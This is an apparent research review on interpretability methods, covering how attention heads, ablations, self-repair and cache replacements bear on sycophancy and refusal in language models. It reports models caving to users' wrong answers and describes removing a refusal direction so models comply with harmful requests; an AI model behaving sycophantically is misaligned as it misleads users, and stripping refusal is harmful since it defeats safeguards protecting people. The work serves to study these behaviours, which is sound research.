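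*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that would involve first values and then queries. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stated opinion begins to affect the residual stream at the last prompt token around layer 12, but the model starts retrieving its answer only at layer 17. A small set of early heads brings in the opinion. Simple classifiers could decode the user's wrong answer from these heads' outputs, but decoded the correct answer poorly. Removing a few of the heads eliminated most of the sycophantic switches and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion.

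The later heads retrieve an answer whether or not the user has stated an opinion, but an opinion redirects them to the wrong one. They compute their queries from the residual vector at the last prompt token, which by then contains the opinion. The early heads could therefore pass on the opinion through their values, and the later heads could use it in their queries to select an option. This would help explain why both queries and values moved part of the difference in Tulu, whose six middle layers cover the depth where the opinion first arrives. However, Chen and colleagues replaced whole head outputs, so their experiments don't test these steps separately.

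### More or less weight on any suggestion

If training changes how much a model attends to a suggestion, correct suggestions should gain or lose influence along with wrong ones. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention on the suggestion to a tenth, they removed 75% of the added caving to wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions added.

Training against sycophancy had a similar result. A follow-up paper, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), trained two models with four methods meant to make their answers the same with and without a cue. All four reduced how often the models gave in to the kind of cue used in training, but correct cues generally lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Resetting the previously identified heads still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining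 errors, so the training had not removed the mechanism.

For two of the methods, copying the trained weights from a block of attention layers below those heads into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers. Because the test copied whole attention layers, it shows how deep in the model the change is but doesn't separate routing from values. It agrees with the weight-copying result, in which training affected caving mainly through layers below the heads that carry it.

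### What the shares leave unexplained

A share of 0.50 for queries means that they account for half of the difference between two checkpoints, and that difference is small compared with the model's whole tendency towards sycophancy. On one set of questions, Tulu already had a susceptibility of 0.47 after its first stage of chat training, before DPO or RL. The final stage added less than 0.08 in every test. These figures come from different questions, so the comparison is rough, but most of the model's sycophancy clearly existed before the change that the swap explains.

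DPO can make a model more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trained models on preference data generated by pairs of teacher models. Each trained model's sycophancy correlated strongly with the ratio of its two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement. Any such effect in Tulu or OLMo would already be in both checkpoints, so swapping attention patterns between them could not show whether it depends on routing.

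The group of heads also matters much less outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions in which the user stated a belief, resetting these heads reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best random set reversed 5.4%. Chen and colleagues, however, report that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8 of the 10 early heads with the largest effects were the same for trivia and multiple-choice questions. Both results can hold because they concern partly different heads, and because the same heads can rank highest in both formats while accounting for much less of the behaviour in one.

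Sycophancy is not a single mechanism, even within one model. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without naming another answer, the overlap in the top 10 fell to 4. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three forms of sycophancy and found that they shared many heads. However, removing all the most important heads for the most specialised form disrupted less than 5% of the layer's causal effect.

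### Why values can still lead for other behaviours

These findings are compatible with Lin and colleagues' result that reused values mattered more than reused keys for safety behaviour. That comparison left out the queries, which had the largest share of the effect here, and in OLMo the ranking of keys and values depends on the direction of the swap. The contents of the prompt may also matter, as they seemed to for steering. When a user suggests an answer, the prompt contains both the correct and the wrong option, so a head can attend to either, whereas a dangerous request usually contains no refusal to attend to.

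The sycophancy result is harder to reconcile with the steering experiment in which holding attention weights fixed made little difference to refusal. That experiment tested a refusal vector added by the researchers, while Gupta and colleagues tested a change produced by ordinary training. The results could therefore differ because the behaviours differ or because the researchers changed them in different ways. Swapping attention patterns between two checkpoints that refuse at different rates would help separate these explanations.

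## Why one attention component is weak evidence about behaviour

The sycophancy experiments swapped the attention patterns of every head in six layers at once. Many claims about attention rest on only a single component, such as a head that attends to a suspicious word, a value from which a probe can decode refusal, or a key whose removal changes an answer. Such evidence can mislead in several ways, most of which researchers can check for.

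### A head found on one task often does other things

Researchers usually identify important attention heads by testing a model on a narrow set of prompts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool built at Anthropic that shows what a head does across ordinary text. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and concluded that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

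One of their examples is an early-layer head that researchers had studied for its role in breaking lines of text. It attends from one newline to the previous one, which helps the model work out how long the current line is. On ordinary text, the same head did two unrelated things. It attended from the second part of a long word to the first ("ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability"), and from the last three digits of a year to the first digit (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776").

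Tokens that look different to a reader can still produce similar activations, so the head's three behaviours might have been one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest, and plotted them along the few directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Their description of the head was still incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor their analysis of individual examples had shown this limit.

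If ablating this head made the model refuse fewer dangerous requests, the head might carry refusal, or the ablation might just have made the model worse at recognising the name of a poison that its tokenizer splits in two.

A second head is more relevant to the sycophancy experiments. Earlier work had identified it as the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. Its queries and keys seemed to connect content the model had marked as relevant to a point where the model was about to use such content, and its values copied that content. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. A head like this could change a sycophantic answer even if it has nothing to do with agreeing with users. That would fit the finding that the sycophancy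 heads in Llama-3.1-8B mattered little outside multiple choice.

The word at a position also doesn't always show what its key represents. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends between a country and something that doesn't belong to it. In a text about Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a", and the later head's key encoded them. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

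A researcher can check what a head does by observing it on broad text, writing down a rule for when it attends, and testing that rule on new inputs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines single-head ablations in GPT-2 small and gives three conditions for an ablation to support a causal claim. The researcher should verify what the code removes, use a graded measure that isn't already near its maximum or minimum, and compare the head with random heads and heads from the same layer on data not used to select it.

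Measuring only the first token of an answer can also mislead. Tao and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model another version's cache and then restored its normal attention outputs. The first token matched the model's normal answer on all 96 retrieval queries, but the complete answer matched on only 90.

### The effects of separate heads do not add up

In one small forum study, Qwen1.5-1.8B read a list of four fruits followed by three of them, and had to name the missing one. The experiment copied head outputs from a run where the answer was "Mango" into a run where it was "Orange". Each of two heads in layer 12 recovered 17.2% of the difference between the runs when copied alone, but together they recovered 74.8%. Their separate effects sum to 34.4%, so more than half of the joint effect appeared only when both heads were copied. The study used a single pair of prompts, but larger experiments show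 similar patterns.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer from what they have learned when an image contradicts it. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many of these answers, but for 85.5% of the changed answers, no single head's removal was enough to produce the change. The amount of redundancy depends on the model, since the comparable figure in PaliGemma 3B was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

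Removing one head can leave behaviour unchanged even if no other head compensates for it. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total push towards refusal exceeds 0.9, and three heads each supply 0.5. Removing one head leaves 1.0, so the model still refuses every time. Removing two leaves 0.5, and it complies. If we removed one head at a time and measured only the refusal rate, each head would look irrelevant, although each supplies a third of the push. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, single ablations that did not change an answer could still reduce the margin in its favour by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

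The same problem affects sycophancy. When *Gotta Catch them all* removed the ten most important heads together, the disruption was 0.96 times the sum of their separate effects for one form of sycophancy, but 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for the other two. Adding up the effects of removing each head alone would therefore have given a fairly accurate total for the first form and too low a total for the others.

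A researcher can test all four combinations of two components, such as keys and values, but 21 heads have over two million combinations. The practical alternative is to remove groups of heads, compare the effects with those of removing random groups of the same size, and record the margin between answers as well as the final answer.

### Later components can hide an ablation

A component may also seem unimportant because other components compensate when it is removed. In the classic case, GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives somebody a drink, and three attention heads help it name Mary as the recipient. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and these backups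 together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) gave this kind of self-repair its best-known name and used a toy model to show why it is hard to interpret. Let a component output $x$, normally equal to some input $u$, and let the final output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ comes from a later component. If setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged, the ablation alone cannot distinguish between two explanations. The later component may always cancel the first ($f = -x$), so that $y$ is always zero and the first component never affects it. Or $f$ may normally be zero and become $u$ only when $x$ is set to zero, so that the first component normally supplies the whole output and the later one is a complete backup.

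Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, but its strength varied between prompts and sometimes exceeded the effect that the ablation had removed. They attributed part of the repair to a change in the final normalisation step and part to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the ablated head.

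Researchers still disagree about whether backups switch on. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant, and look for components whose importance grows after the main ones are gone. If $E(h)$ is the size of the effect of ablating head $h$ in the intact model, and $E(h \mid S)$ is the same after ablating a set $S$, they rank heads by

$$E(h \mid S) - E(h).$$

This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads. When the researchers removed the main heads and held the heads they had identified at their normal outputs, performance fell sharply.

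In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components already oppose the signal in normal use, and that an ablation just removes this opposition along with the signal, so nothing needs to switch on. Suppose a head pushes towards refusal with a strength of 1.0, and a later neuron always adds −0.4 times that push. The net push is 0.6. Deleting the head removes both, so the output falls by 0.6 rather than 1.0, as if something had repaired 40% of the damage.

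They tested this in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the task of judging whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to changes in the main signal, as the argument predicts, and 52 of these opposed it. In the GPT-2 example, they could test ten heads. Seven followed the rule, and all seven opposed the main heads. But they studied one task at one position, mostly through individual neurons, and they say their findings may not apply to longer answers.

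Other recent work suggests that opposition between components is common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, even without ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copied words became almost inactive, as expected if the removals weakened opposition. But cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so the backups are not simply reacting to the loss of that input.

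Both accounts imply that a small effect from removing a key or value is poor evidence that it plays no part in a disposition. One useful control is to remove the component together with its likely backups. Another is to hold all later components at their normal outputs, which shows what the component contributes directly.

### Removing something means putting something else in its place

A cache entry always contains some numbers, so "removing" it means choosing a replacement. Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, show how much this choice matters. After a model had processed a prompt, they replaced the keys and values of all the prompt's tokens from a chosen layer upwards. In one condition the replacements were all zeros, and in the other they came from a prompt with the same chat template but with the user's text replaced by the letter "a"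 repeated to the same length.

Qwen3-4B normally solved 90% of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 88% when filler entries replaced the originals from layer 30 upwards, but only 48% when zeros replaced them. When the zeros started at layer 27, it solved 1%, and its answers turned into loops such as "dog dog dog". The gap between zeros and filler appeared in all four models tested, and on programming problems too.

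One possible reason is that zeroed tokens still receive attention. A zeroed key has a score of 0 with every query, and the softmax turns that score into a positive weight because $e^0 = 1$. If a head can read 100 zeroed tokens and one new token with a score of 2, the new token gets a weight of only $7.39/107.39$, or about 7%. The other 93% goes to values of zero, so the head's output shrinks to 7% of what it would be without the zeroed tokens. A second possible reason is that zeroing removes the attention sink. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues did not test either explanation, and they can't say whether the filler works because of the template markers, the length or the positions.

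The filler results show that the model mostly needed something normal to attend to in the upper layers. A researcher who tried only zeros would have concluded that the entries there hold information the task needs. The model does still need some of the user's text in those layers. With filler from layer 27, it calculated a 10% discount when the problem said 30%.

However, filler would be a poor control for many dispositions because it keeps the template tokens. In the cache transplants between models, fine-tuning seemed to place several behaviours in those tokens. If a refusal habit sits there, filler from the same model would leave it intact.

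Entries from another real prompt can cause the opposite problem by adding a behaviour. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues prompted the model to sort coordinates with one algorithm, then early in its answer gave it the cache of a prompt about sorting email addresses with another. The model switched to the second algorithm and began splitting the coordinates as though they were email addresses.

Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for the size of a replacement. Suppose a component has an activation of $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Write $m$ for the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a dose of

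$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 is the activation's normal value, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 is the opposite prompt's value. If the activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a false one, then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, far beyond the value for a false statement. This ablation adds a very strong signal for "false" more than it removes the signal for "true". Replacing the activation with an average over many prompts gives a dose closer to 0 overall, but the dose can still be far from 0 for a particular pair.

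The best control is to compare several replacements for the component, including the midpoint between its activations on matched prompts, and to check that the model's answers stay coherent. If zeroing the component removes a disposition but a neutral replacement doesn't, the loss may come from general damage to the model. Similar damage may also explain why the key edits in the steering experiments failed.

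### A large attention weight can have little effect

The token with most of the attention weight does not necessarily have most of the influence, because a token contributes its weight times its value, and some heavily attended tokens have very small values. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token, which usually acts as the attention sink, typically had a value 3 to 10 times smaller than those of other tokens in the same head, across five models.

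*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of each token's whole contribution instead. In the notation used here, this is

$$\lVert a_j\, W_O v_j \rVert.$$

A token can receive much of the attention but contribute little to the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that, in several models that process images, sinks within the image received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's size. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. Gemma-4 was an exception. In layers where its image tokens could not reach the usual sink in the text, the image sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing their contribution changed the output's direction a lot.

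A small value can still have a large effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that sink values tend to point against the values of other tokens. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and the value $(-0.1, 0)$, while another token has a weight of 0.1 and the value $(1, 0)$. The two contributions almost cancel, so the output is $(0.01, 0)$. Setting the sink's value to zero makes the output ten times as large. Giving the sink all the attention also makes the output larger, at $(-0.1, 0)$. This matches the paper's finding that heads produce their smallest outputs when the sink gets much of the attention but not all of it.

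Tokens can also be influential while getting almost no attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a small transformer trained on a problem in number theory, whose inputs are numbered coefficients. Patching the coefficient for the prime 31 changed the output most, although that coefficient got less than 1% of the attention in the head shown. The coefficient for 11 was one of the two that got the most attention but was not among the ten most influential. In *Gotta Catch them all*, measures based on attention missed one of the heads involved in sycophancy, and only ablation identified it.

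A signed measure is more useful than length for studying a disposition. If $u$ is a direction that pushes the model towards refusal, $a_j\,u^\top W_O v_j$ is the amount that token $j$ adds to or subtracts from that push. In the example with the sink, if $u$ is $(1,0)$, the sink contributes −0.09 and the other token +0.10. This measure covers only the direct effect in one layer, so we still need an intervention to confirm the result. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field has moved from visualising attention to intervening on heads.

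### Readable information may go unused

If a probe can detect refusal in a value, the value contains that information, but the earlier algebra gave reasons why attention might not use it. Ahmad and colleagues found clear cases of this in trained models, though mostly in feed-forward neurons. They searched each model's weights for components that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" and "lie". These words made every component they found look relevant to deciding whether a statement is true.

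In each model, just one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the decision. Some of the others had no measurable effect, and some pushed against the correct answer. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the margin for the correct answer by 5.7 in normal use, but raised it by 8.7 when the researchers strongly reversed the main signal. No label based on the neuron's vocabulary could have predicted this change. Similarly, in the persona swaps, vectors that closely matched the target persona did not always make the model write like that persona.

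Information can also be short-lived. In the models that Patrawala and colleagues studied, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so a layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened most often at numbers, punctuation, line breaks and words such as "user" and "assistant". Several of these also appear in chat templates, where fine-tuned dispositions seem to collect. A disposition that a probe finds there in one layer might be partly gone in the next, although nobody has tested this for refusal or a persona.

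The removal test suggested for steering also works as a control here if the researcher compares the decoded direction with random directions of the same size. If the probe succeeds but the removal has no effect, the model may not use the information or may have another copy of it. Repeating the removal in several layers at once helps distinguish these two cases.

### Refusal is readable throughout the residual stream

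A disposition may also originate outside the keys and values. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in 13 chat models. They computed it by subtracting the average residual vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones.

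To remove a direction $\hat u$ of length 1 from a residual vector $x$, they subtract the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat u\,(\hat u^\top x).$$

Everything that reads the residual stream then receives a different input. Suppose $x = (1, 2)$ and the second number is the component along the refusal direction, so $x' = (1, 0)$. If a head's key is the first number plus half the second, its key falls from 2 to 1. If a head's value is the second number, its value falls from 2 to 0. A feed-forward neuron that activates when the second number exceeds the first switches off. If the model stops refusing, any of these three changes could be responsible.

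Several kinds of component also write this direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals due to missing knowledge. In three fine-tuned models, most attention heads contributed little to either kind, but the outputs of a fairly small group aligned with the refusal directions. Heads that contributed strongly to one kind tended to contribute to the other. Late feed-forward layers also contributed, most visibly to the part specific to missing knowledge. The contribution scores measure how closely a component's output matches a direction, so they are better evidence of which components write the refusal signal than of which later read it.

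A researcher can test each component separately by removing the direction from one input at a time. The keys would be computed as $W_K x'$, where $x'$ is the input with the direction removed, while the values were still computed as $W_V x$. The researcher would then do the reverse, and repeat the test for the queries and the feed-forward layers. The steering experiment on refusal did part of this, but only for a vector that the researchers had added. Combinations of inputs also need testing, since removing the direction from the keys alone may have no effect while the values still carry it.

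### Some models have no separate keys and values to swap

All these tests assume that each token has its own key and value. In multi-head latent attention, which several recent models use to save memory, the cache instead holds one compressed vector $c_j$ per token, and the model computes both from it:

$$k_j = W_{K}^{\text{up}}\, c_j, \qquad v_j = W_{V}^{\text{up}}\, c_j.$$

A small extra part of the key, which encodes position, is usually stored separately. Changing $c_j$ generally changes both the key and the value, so swapping cached vectors can't show whether the key or the value matters. A researcher can still compare them by letting the model expand both runs' compressed vectors, then combining one run's keys with the other's values. In DeepSeek-V4, where one vector serves as both key and value, the researcher could use the donor's vector for the attention scores and the recipient's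 for the weighted average, or the reverse.

Linear attention is a bigger departure. In Qwen3.5-4B, 24 of the 32 attention layers keep a running state instead of a key and a value for each token. In the simplest version of this design, the state $S$ is a table of numbers that the model updates at every token and then multiplies by the current query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad r_t = S_t\, q_t.$$

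The state is a sum of products of keys and values, and different keys and values can give the same product. Doubling a token's key has exactly the same effect on the state as doubling its value, because $v(2k)^\top = (2v)k^\top$. Once the model has processed the prompt, no experiment on the state alone can be used to determine which of the two changed. In Qwen's version, old content also fades and is partly overwritten, which makes individual tokens even harder to recover.

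Researchers therefore have to separate keys from values while the model processes the prompt. They could run the donor and recipient side by side and, at each token, build the recipient's state from the donor's keys and the recipient's own values, then repeat the run with the roles reversed. Swapping keys and values only in the eight ordinary layers would be easier, but if the behaviour stayed the same, the other 24 layers might be carrying it.
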